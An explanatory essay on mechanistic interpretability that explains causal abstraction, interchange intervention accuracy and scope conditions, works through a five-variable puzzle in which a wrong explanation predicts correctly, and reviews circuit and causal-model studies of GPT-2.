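# Necessary and sufficient conditions for a mechanistic explanation: why correct predictions are not enough

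## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network claims

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and passes on new numbers, called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what each activation should stand for, so a network can work well without anyone knowing how.

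A mechanistic explanation describes the steps by which a network gets from input to output, in terms a person can follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such descriptions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, the explanations concern the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace how causes lead to effects, and can turn out to be false. A simple description can be wrong about how the network arrives at its outputs even if it gives the same outputs on every input anyone tries, which makes the error easy to miss.

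Neural networks are unusual to explain because an engineer can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where scientists have no such access, and points out that the low-level causal facts about a network are in one sense already known. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox" because a teacher can walk a class through every multiplication and still be unable to say whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) observes that the full record of which number feeds into which is a complete causal graph, but one far too large to interpret directly. Researchers still need a summary that is both intelligible and true. Readers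 can judge for themselves whether a summary is intelligible, but they need to know what it claims before they can judge whether it is true.

### Causal models, interventions and the alignment map

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each non-input variable that computes its value from other variables. The user supplies the input values, and the rules determine the remaining values. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its rule with a constant, leaving the other rules unchanged.

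A neural network fits this definition, with its activations as variables and its arithmetic as rules. It is the low-level model. The high-level model is the simpler causal model that someone offers as an explanation of the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A person doing this sum might add the first two numbers and then add the third. Written as a causal model, with an intermediate variable $S$ and an output $O$, that procedure is:

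$$S = x + y, \qquad O = S + z$$

Call this the two-step model. A one-step model adds all three numbers at once:

$$P = x + y + z, \qquad O = P$$

The two models give the same output for every input, so no number of correct sums can be evidence for one over the other. There are also other candidates. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, remark that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps.

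A mechanistic explanation describes what a particular network does. Suppose two networks, both small enough to read, add $x$, $y$ and $z$ perfectly. Each has two hidden activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an output $o = h_1 + h_2$. In the two-step network, $h_1$ is $x + y$ and $h_2$ is $z$. In the one-step network, $h_1$ is $x + y + z$ and $h_2$ is always 0.

Comparing a high-level model with either network requires an alignment map, a rule that specifies which part of the low-level model corresponds to each high-level variable and how to read the variable's value from that part. The map gives every high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap, and puts the activations that the explanation ignores into a leftover group. For the two-step model and the two-step network, the map pairs $S$ with $h_1$ and $O$ with $o$, and puts $h_2$ in the leftover group. In real networks,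 the counterpart of $S$ is usually a pattern spread over many activations, and researchers have to search for it.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when matched interventions on the two models have matching effects. Intervening on the network and then translating the result upward must give the same answer as translating upward first and then intervening on the high-level model. With an input $b$ and an intervention $i$ on the low-level model $L$, the condition on the high-level model $H$ is:

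$$\tau\big(L_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

Here $L_i(b)$ is the list of all the values in the network when it runs on $b$ under the intervention. The other three symbols are parts of the alignment map: $\delta$ translates inputs, $\omega$ translates interventions, and $\tau$ computes the high-level values from the low-level ones. The equation must hold for every input and for every intervention that the map can translate.

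Suppose the two-step network runs on (1, 2, 3) and an experimenter forces $h_1$ to 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, and the map converts these values to $S$ = 9 and $O$ = 12. If the experimenter instead forces $S$ to 9 in the two-step model and runs it on (1, 2, 3), the result is also $S$ = 9 and $O$ = 12, so the equation holds.

The two-step model fails for the one-step network. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 4) both give $h_1$ = 6, but $S$ should be 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so no rule can recover $S$ from $h_1$. Using $h_2$ as well doesn't help, because it never changes.

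The one-step model, by contrast, is a causal abstraction of both networks if the map pairs $P$ with the whole hidden layer and reads the value of $P$ as $h_1 + h_2$. It fits both because it makes no claim about the order of the additions. Pîslar and colleagues tested models of this kind on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to add. They call the one-step model the trivial model, because it is always accurate and leaves the network a black box.

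An abstraction may also leave out connections. Geiger and colleagues, who devised the adder example, note that a correct high-level model may have only a few links even if every part of the network is connected to every other part. Sparsity alone therefore does not make an explanation wrong.

### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

The definition leaves open which values an experimenter should force on a variable. She could set $h_1$ to a million, a value that no sum of three digits produces, and learn little about how the network normally adds. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that actually arise in the model. An interchange intervention does this with two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. The experimenter runs the model on the source and records the value of a variable $V$. She then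 runs the model on the base with $V$ forced to the recorded value:

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = \text{output of } M \text{ on } b \text{ with } V \text{ set to its value on } s$$

Activation patching, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls "the primary tool in mechanistic interpretability", uses the same operation. The network produces each patched value on some input, but there may be no single input that produces that value together with the rest of the base run.

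Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions on which the two models give the same output. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs, with $S$ paired with $h_1$:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, S) = \mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, h_1)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the measure and defined it over every ordered pair of possible inputs. For large networks, researchers test a sample of pairs.

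The table shows this for the two-step model as an explanation of the one-step network, using the inputs (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 1, 3).

| Base | Source | Two-step model | One-step network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 15 | no |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 1, 3) | 7 + 1 + 3 = 11 | 11 | yes |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 | 6 | no |
| (4, 5, 6) | (7, 1, 3) | 7 + 1 + 6 = 14 | 11 | no |
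| (7, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6 | yes |
| (7, 1, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 15 | no |

Three more pairs use the same input as base and source. These match automatically because the intervention changes nothing. On such pairs, IIA is the same as the ordinary accuracy of the outputs. In total, 5 of the 9 pairs match, an IIA of about 56%. The two-step network would match on all 9.

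For the same network and explanation, the score depends heavily on which pairs go into it. In this example the outputs match if and only if base and source have the same $z$. Over all inputs with digits from 0 to 9, that happens for one pair in ten, so the IIA is 10%. If every input in the set has $z$ = 3, the IIA is 100%.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Someone who offers a high-level model as an explanation may be claiming any of three things, and published work does not always make clear which.

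The weakest claim is output agreement, meaning that the two models give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. This is the usual standard for judging a trained network, but systems that work differently can meet it perfectly. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on pictures of three handwritten digits in which the ink colour indicated the digit. A network could get the right answer from either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on images held back from training. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape-based answer on 26% of the edits, the same rate as an answer based on colour alone. Testing on more images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because shape and colour always indicated the same digit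 in them.

A stronger claim is that, on the stated input set, matched interventions on the two models also have matching effects, both inside the network and at its input. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, defines causal abstraction in this way, relative to a particular dataset of input pairs. Geiger and colleagues, who proposed IIA, give a small example where output agreement holds but this stronger claim fails. Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It has two hidden activations and outputs "true" when their sum is greater than 1. The high-level model pairs one activation with each input, but in the network each activation also depends slightly on the other input. The first activation is 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, and the second is 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

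The network gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. An interchange can replace its first activation with the value from the source input (true, false), while the second keeps its value from the base input (false, true). The high-level model then combines "true" with "true" and gives "true". The network adds 0.45 to 0.5 and gives "false" because the sum is less than 1. Six of the 32 possible interchanges fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. One more training step, aimed at the interchanges, raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers.

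Mechanism agreement is the strongest claim, that the dependencies in the high-level model are those by which the network actually computes its output. Mueller and colleagues take a mechanism to be a causal chain from a cause to an effect, so mechanism agreement is a claim about the links of that chain. For the one-step network on inputs where $z$ is always 3, the two-step model has the first two properties, because it gives the right output every time and passes every interchange test. It lacks mechanism agreement because it adds $z$ after the intermediate sum, while the network has already added $z$ by the time it forms $h_1$.

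Geiger and colleagues do not treat the third claim as separate. They hold that when IIA is 1 over every pair of possible inputs, the causal model is an explanation of how the network behaves. The adder is a counterexample to drawing the same conclusion from a perfect score on a narrow set of input pairs, but not to their claim, because its IIA over every pair of digit inputs is only 10%.

### Scope conditions, and what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

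A scope condition explicitly states the inputs on which an explanation is claimed to hold. For example, "$z$ = 3" would be a scope condition for the two-step model of the one-step network. Anyone who follows this condition will predict the network's outputs correctly and know not to rely on the model for other inputs.

A condition is necessary for a claim if the claim cannot be true without it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees the claim. Output agreement is necessary for mechanism agreement, because a description that computes the wrong sum cannot be how the network computed the right one. Agreement under interventions is also necessary, given the right alignment map. If $h_1$ plays the role of $S$, setting either to a given value must have the same effect. On a restricted input set, the two conditions together are still not sufficient, as the case of $z$ = 3 shows. Explanations of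 large networks rarely meet even the necessary conditions exactly, so researchers argue from high scores rather than perfect ones.

It remains disputed whether stating the condition under which a causal model predicts correctly is enough to make it a good mechanistic explanation. A commenter on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that a model that holds only when two inputs are equal should explicitly state the condition "x_1=x_2". The post's author replied that the condition would be sufficient for correct predictions but would not make the model a good mechanistic explanation of what happens on those inputs.

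## A small example in which a wrong explanation predicts correctly

The causal model behind that exchange has five variables, each either 0 or 1, so a reader can check every claim about it by hand. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, a PhD student at the Copenhagen Causality Lab, published *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* in July 2025. He disputes the idea that a high-level model which passes the causal abstraction test must describe how the low-level model works. During his PhD he visited Thomas Icard, one of the developers of causal abstraction, at Stanford, and he thanks Icard and Atticus Geiger in the post for discussing the puzzle with him.

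### The five-variable model and the chain

The low-level model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, two intermediate variables, $X_3$ and $X_4$, and an output, $X_5$. These rules reproduce all the values that Jørgensen gives:

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

The value of $X_1$ passes to $X_3$ and from there to the output. The value of $X_2$ passes only to $X_4$, and no other variable depends on $X_4$. Jørgensen takes it as intuitively clear that $X_1$ causes the output and $X_2$ is irrelevant. A definition that Geiger and colleagues use gives the same answer. They call one variable a parent of another if changing the first, with all others held fixed, can change the value that the rule assigns to the second. By this definition, $X_1$ is a parent of $X_3$ and $X_2$ is not, because changing $X_2$ alone never changes $X_3$.

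The high-level model is a chain of three variables that copies its input:

$$Y_2 = Y_1, \qquad Y_3 = Y_2$$

Anyone who offers the chain as an explanation must also supply an alignment map. Jørgensen pairs $Y_3$ with the output $X_5$ and $Y_2$ with $X_3$, but $Y_1$ could correspond to either input. The $X_1$ alignment pairs $Y_1$ with $X_1$, and the $X_2$ alignment pairs it with $X_2$. Under the $X_1$ alignment, the chain describes a path from $X_1$ through $X_3$ to $X_5$, which exists in the low-level model. Under the $X_2$ alignment, the chain describes a path that starts at $X_2$ instead, which is wrong because $X_3$ does not depend on $X_2$.

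| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Actual output | Chain under the $X_1$ alignment | Chain under the $X_2$ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The chain predicts the output correctly on all four inputs under the $X_1$ alignment and on two of the four under the $X_2$ alignment. A single run on (1, 0) or (0, 1) reveals the mistake.

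### Passing the test on two inputs

Jørgensen then assumes that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Real data can have this property. In the coloured digits that Khanzadeh and colleagues used for training, ink colour and shape always indicated the same digit.

His version of the causal abstraction test starts from the high-level model. For each intervention $i$ on an intermediate variable of the chain, there has to be a matching intervention on the low-level model, which he writes as $\mathrm{Imp}(i)$, short for its implementation. With $M$ for the low-level model and $M^*$ for the chain, the condition is:

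$$\tau\big(M_{\mathrm{Imp}(i)}(x_1, x_2)\big) = M^*_i\big(\tau_1(x_1, x_2)\big)$$

Here $\tau_1$ translates the inputs, and $\tau$ computes the high-level values as before. Under the $X_2$ alignment, $\tau_1(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_2$, and $\tau$ keeps the values of $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$. The only intermediate variable in the chain is $Y_2$, and Jørgensen implements "set $Y_2$ to $y$" as "set $X_3$ to $y$". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that whether an experiment can refute a causal model depends on which actions count as which interventions, so Jørgensen has to state this choice.

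The condition holds for the input (0, 0) and the intervention that sets $Y_2$ to 1. In the low-level model, the experimenter forces $X_3$ to 1. Both inputs and $X_4$ stay at 0, and $X_5$ copies $X_3$ and becomes 1. The five values are (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), and $\tau$ turns them into (0, 1, 1). In the chain, the input (0, 0) gives $Y_1$ = 0, and forcing $Y_2$ to 1 makes $Y_3$ equal 1, so the result is again (0, 1, 1).

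There are six checks of this kind, three for each input:

| Input | Intervention | Five low-level values | After translation | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | $Y_2$ := 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | $Y_2$ := 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | none | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
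| (1, 1) | $Y_2$ := 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | $Y_2$ := 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The last two columns agree in every row, so on these inputs the chain is a valid causal abstraction under the $X_2$ alignment. The $X_1$ alignment, which keeps the value of $X_1$ instead of $X_2$, produces the same table because the two values are equal in all six runs. No test that uses only these runs can distinguish the two alignments.

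Jørgensen claims that similar definitions, including one by Geiger and colleagues, have the same weakness. In their framework, the experimenter also sets the inputs by intervention, so restricting the inputs to (0, 0) and (1, 1) means allowing only interventions that give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same value.

### Why interventions on the middle variable miss the error

Forcing $Y_2$ hides the mismatch between the low-level values and the chain. Suppose the experimenter sets $Y_2$ to $y$ on an arbitrary input $(x_1, x_2)$. Under the $X_2$ alignment, the low-level values translate to $(x_2, y, y)$, which is also what the chain gives, so the two agree on every input, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without an intervention, the low-level values translate to $(x_2, x_1, x_1)$, while the chain gives $(x_2, x_2, x_2)$, so they agree only if $x_1 = x_2$.

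The four inputs therefore give twelve checks, and the $X_2$ alignment fails two of them, both in ordinary runs with no intervention. Forcing $Y_2$ to a fixed value never reveals the error, because the false part of the explanation is how $Y_2$ depends on $Y_1$, and the intervention replaces exactly that rule with a constant. The chain's only other dependency, of $Y_3$ on $Y_2$, is correct under either alignment, since $X_5$ does copy $X_3$.

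The interventions do rule out some wrong explanations. For example, one wrong map pairs $Y_1$ with $X_2$ and $Y_2$ with $X_4$, so that the chain describes a path through $X_4$. This map fits the ordinary runs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because all five variables have the same value in each run. But when the experimenter forces $X_4$ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output stays at 0, while the chain predicts 1. The map therefore fails the test on the same two inputs on which the $X_2$ alignment passes.

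Geiger and colleagues want researchers to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings, and they offer causal abstraction as a common language for stating that requirement precisely. The $X_2$ alignment is not such a story, because one of its two links on the path to the output is correct. The other link is false, and a partly correct explanation like this may be harder to recognize as wrong than one that is wrong throughout.

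### Interchange interventions on the same two inputs

An interchange intervention takes the forced value from a run on a source input. With two inputs there are four ordered pairs of base and source. In the chain, the experimenter forces $Y_2$ to its value on the source, which under the $X_2$ alignment is the source's $x_2$, and the output takes that value. In the low-level model, she forces $X_3$ to its value on the source, which is the source's $x_1$, and the output takes that value instead. The base affects neither output. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in both sources, the two models agree on all four pairs:

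| Base | Source | Chain under the $X_2$ alignment | Low-level model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |

The IIA is 100%. The $X_1$ alignment scores 100% too.

With all four inputs, there are sixteen pairs. The $X_2$ alignment fails on the eight pairs whose source is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its IIA falls to 50%, while the $X_1$ alignment stays at 100%. Interchange interventions can expose an error that forcing $Y_2$ to a fixed value cannot, because the value they force comes from an ordinary run on the source, where the false dependency is still in place. On the source (1, 0), for example, $Y_2$ is 0 and $X_3$ is 1.

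The result depends on whether the new inputs are used as bases or sources. Suppose an experimenter uses all four inputs as bases but takes her sources only from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The IIA stays at 100%, on eight pairs out of eight, even though the chain gives the wrong output for two of the bases when she runs it normally. Readers can judge what a perfect score covers only if the report lists the sources as well as the bases.

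### The exchange about "x1 = x2"

Jørgensen anticipated the objection that if (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only inputs, the chain gives the right values on all of them, so perhaps it should count as a valid abstraction. He thinks this misses the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, which in his view is to understand an algorithm's intensional properties (how it computes). Researchers may then use that understanding to predict its extensional properties (what it outputs). He gives the example of a network that adds two numbers. A researcher who finds the addition inside the network can predict the output for any new pair. Relying on the $X_2$ alignment instead would lead them to predict 0 for the input (1, 0), where the correct output is 1.

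In the comments, a reader pointed out that a low-level model can always change its behaviour just outside the tested inputs, whatever the explanation. Jørgensen agreed and found this unsurprising, but said his main point was that causal abstractions can misrepresent the mechanism.

Another commenter asked whether the errors on (0, 1) and (1, 0) were meant to reveal a fault that the explanation already has on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Jørgensen agreed that they were, but added that faithful mechanistic explanations and generalization are closely related. His objection therefore applies even if no one ever runs the model on unequal inputs.

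The proposal to attach the condition "x1 = x2" came from the same comment, and there is a good reason for it. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work with high probability on their usual inputs but fail on specially constructed ones, known as adversarial examples. An explanation of the model's typical behaviour would be useful even if it failed on adversarial examples. The commenter therefore wanted to allow explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, provided that each came with a stated scope.

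Jørgensen gave no argument for his reply that correct predictions are not enough, but the five-variable model contains what is needed to make one.

### Why the condition is necessary

Under the $X_2$ alignment, the claim "the chain gives the correct output on every input" is false, because the chain gives the wrong output on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The claim is true if it is restricted to inputs with $x_1 = x_2$. Keeping this explanation therefore requires stating that restriction, since without it the explanation gives false predictions for the other two inputs.

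The condition $x_1 = x_2$ is also the least restrictive one that makes the claim true. Requiring both inputs to be 0 would work too, but it would unnecessarily exclude (1, 1). Any condition that allows (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes the claim false.

An explanation needs a scope condition when it holds on some inputs but fails on others. The chain needs one under the $X_2$ alignment because it fails on some inputs there. Under the $X_1$ alignment, the chain is right on all four inputs and passes all twelve checks, so it needs no restriction. Adding "x1 = x2" would leave it true but would withhold correct predictions for two inputs.

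### Why the condition is not sufficient

Correct predictions under a stated condition are not enough to make a high-level model a correct account of the mechanism on those inputs. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), where $x_1 = x_2$, the chain predicts the low-level model's output correctly under both the $X_1$ alignment and the $X_2$ alignment. But the two alignments give different accounts of the mechanism. In the first, $X_3$ gets its value from $X_1$, and in the second, from $X_2$. The second account is false, because the rule is $X_3 = X_1$. Requiring agreement under interventions on $Y_2$ would not rule it out, because both alignments pass that test as well.

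The $X_2$ alignment is not even the only rival. An alignment map could compute $Y_1$ from both inputs together. To pass the checks on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it has to give 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, but what it gives for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is free. That allows four maps with binary values:

| How the map computes $Y_1$ | Value on (1, 0) | Value on (0, 1) | Correct outputs on all four inputs |
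|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |

All four maps pass every check on the restricted inputs. Their predictions are all correct because x1 = x2, so this condition gives no reason to prefer one map over another.

A defender of the condition could answer that there is no choice to make between "copy $X_1$" and "copy $X_2$", because they are the same function on (0, 0) and (1, 1). In a footnote, Jørgensen himself invites readers who dislike the restricted range to treat $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a single variable with the value (0, 0) or (1, 1). All four maps then become one, which sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1. But if a causal model is only a table of values for the inputs that occur, it no longer records that $X_1$ matters and $X_2$ does not.

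That answer works for the table of values but not for a machine that somebody has built. In a neural network with the same structure, $X_3$ could be a weighted sum of the two inputs, with a weight of 1 on $X_1$ and a weight of 0 on $X_2$. Those weights are the same for every input, and an engineer can read them without running the network. Even during a run on (0, 0), $X_3$ does not get its value from $X_2$. Geiger and colleagues' definition of a parent captures this difference because it considers every combination of values, including those with $x_1$ = 1 and $x_2$ = 0. If those combinations are excluded, the weights still differ, but an experimenter can't detect this through the inputs without changing $X_1$ or $X_2$ by itself.

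The explanation also can't be defended on the grounds that its condition, "provided that $x_1 = x_2$", gives a careful reader a clue that $X_1$ matters. A scope condition gives no information about inputs outside it. A researcher whose data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can write "$x_1 = x_2$" to describe her data without knowing what happens elsewhere. If her reader also knew that the prediction is wrong whenever the inputs differ, he could work out that the output always equals $x_1$, because the output is either 0 or 1. But he can't learn that from the condition.

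Jørgensen draws a much broader conclusion. He believes the puzzle has no easy fix and points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, though he acknowledges that he has not argued for this in the post. The example by itself supports a narrower conclusion, because the definition he criticises rejects the $X_2$ alignment when all four inputs are included. Someone who requires a perfect score over every possible pair of inputs, as Geiger and colleagues did when they proposed IIA, can accept everything in the example. But a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so tests on large networks always use a restricted set, and researchers may not know which features of the inputs always occur together in it.

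Predicting the output correctly on every input would not make an explanation correct either. If we pair $Y_1$ with $X_1$, $Y_2$ with $X_4$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$, the chain predicts the output correctly on all four inputs, so its output predictions need no scope condition. Yet it describes a path through $X_4$ that does not exist. Forcing $X_4$ to 1 on the input (0, 0) shows this, because the output remains 0.

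## The view that an explanation with a stated scope is good enough

Some researchers accept an explanation that holds only on certain inputs, as long as those inputs are specified. The commenter who asked for the condition "x1 = x2" took this position. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the stricter standard of agreement under interchange interventions on all inputs.

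### Typical inputs and adversarial ones

The main argument for the scoped view is the commenter's point about mechanisms that fail only on unusual inputs. A short description of such a mechanism will leave those inputs out. A complete description would cover them, but it might be nearly as complicated as the network itself. Anyone who requires an explanation to be true for every input would therefore have to reject most explanations that people can understand.

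GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a group of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Some of the heads detect that John occurs twice. Others use this signal to avoid John when they copy a name into the answer. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a subset of components like this, offered as the explanation of a task.

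The researchers then used their account to write texts that would cause the model to make errors. They added a sentence about Mary, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small had given the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 0.7% of the ordinary texts, and the rate rose to 23.4% with the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that they do not fully understand what the heads do when both names are repeated, and that someone could have found these texts without knowing about the circuit.

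The explanation "the model picks the name that occurs once" would fail a test over all inputs, because it doesn't cover texts in which both names occur twice. But the model does detect duplicates. A reader who also knows the condition, that exactly one name occurs twice, learns how the model usually works and where to expect problems, and rejecting the explanation would lose that information.

The condition has to be right, though. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on inputs from the circuits' own tasks and looked at the worst cases as well as the average. For each task, they took a million pairs of similar inputs and replaced the activity outside the circuit on one input with activity from the other. They measured how far this moved the predicted next-word probabilities from the full model's using KL divergence, which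 is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Task | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a description of Python code | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Giving an end year later than the start year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The circuit for years held up well, giving the same most likely answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases. The circuit for names did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. These are ordinary sentences that anyone would have counted as part of the task. The test was harsher than the original one, because the replacement activity could come from a sentence with a different object and place as well as different names. But the data contained only eight objects, so "sentences of this form" covers far more than anyone had tested.

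Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take results like these as a reason to demand more than good average performance. If people rely on a circuit for safety, attackers or further training may expose the exceptions. A defender of scoped explanations can accept this and add the exceptions to the condition. This is easy for kisses and necklaces, which a reader can recognize in a sentence, but much harder for the other failures, some of which looked random to the two researchers.

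### The common value of two inputs

In the five-variable example, a defender of the scoped view must also answer the objection that the $X_2$ alignment identifies the wrong cause. One reply is that if $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ, the alignment map is only a way of reading their common value and does not identify a cause. The value can be read from either input, since both readings are the same function on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

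Suppose a bar joins two light switches so that they always move together, and only the left one is wired to the lamp. "Raising the bar turns on the lamp" is true. Someone who looks only at the right switch can always tell whether the lamp is on, and she makes no mistake about the wiring as long as she makes no claim about it.

Similarly, "the common value of the inputs passes through $X_3$ to the output" is true on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The reply works for anyone who words the explanation this carefully and is content to leave open which input matters. It does not help someone who writes that $X_2$ determines the output, because that claim is about the wiring.

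Careful wording also requires knowing that the two inputs always agree. Khanzadeh and colleagues used coloured digits in which ink and shape were linked. A researcher who had not noticed the link might report that a network recognizes shapes, although the training images would support only "shape or colour". She would have no reason to choose the weaker wording, because she would not know that colour was a possibility.

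### Assigning inputs to different causal models

Pîslar and colleagues developed a way to use explanations that are each right on only some inputs. Their first network was GPT-2 small, which they trained further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. This task has 1,000 possible inputs, so they could test every pair of inputs.

They wrote seven candidate causal models, each with one intermediate variable $P$. In three models, $P$ holds one of the numbers $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. In another three, it holds the sum of two of these numbers. In the last, the trivial model, it holds the full sum. To find the part of the network that might correspond to $P$, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a group of directions in the network's activations where swapping the activity changes the output as the causal model predicts. They ran the search separately on each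 of the network's 12 layers.

Through layer 4, the models with a single number in $P$ had high IIA, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the trivial model still worked. Between these layers, every model except the trivial one was partly accurate. Of the three models that start by adding a pair, the one that adds $X$ and $Y$ did best. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use $X$ when it processes $Y$ but cannot yet use $Z$.

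A partial score is hard to interpret. If 70% of the interchange interventions succeed, the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the network was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, even within one layer. They therefore defined a "combine" operation, which splits the inputs into groups and assigns each group to its own causal model. Their illustration uses the size of $x$:

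$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + z & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ x + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } x > 6 \end{cases}$$

Here $P_{XY}$ is $x + y$, $P_{YZ}$ is $y + z$ and $P_{XYZ}$ is the full sum. Each intermediate variable has a value only for the inputs in its own group.

Combining models would be too easy if every difficult input could go to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report the share of inputs that do not go there, which they call the strength of the hypothesis:

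$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of all inputs}}$$

In the illustration, the 400 inputs with $x$ above 6 go to the trivial model, so the strength is 60%. A claim that covers more inputs has more chances to be wrong, so strength trades off against IIA.

To find the groups, the researchers first choose a minimum IIA. For each causal model, they test every pair of inputs twice, so that each input serves once as the base and once as the source. They then build a set of inputs, starting with those that succeed in the most tests, and stop when the average success rate would fall below the minimum. They assign the largest set to its model and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

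They applied this to layer 7 of the adding network with minimum scores of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. When the minimum was 90% or more, the combinations covered more inputs than the single models, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At 80%, combining had no advantage.

The second task, which had only 64 possible inputs, was to work out the truth value of a logical expression such as "not (not X and Y)". One candidate procedure works out the inside of the brackets first. Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns this example into "X or not Y". At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. Some combinations of models covered 75%, and one covered 88%. That one combined a model that stores the first operator inside the brackets with a model that stores the first term after De Morgan's step.

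These results show how much a scoped explanation can gain when it can treat inputs differently, and how much its coverage depends on the minimum score. At a minimum of 80%, every candidate covered all 64 inputs, including candidates from two different procedures, so full coverage at that level is no reason to prefer one procedure to the other.

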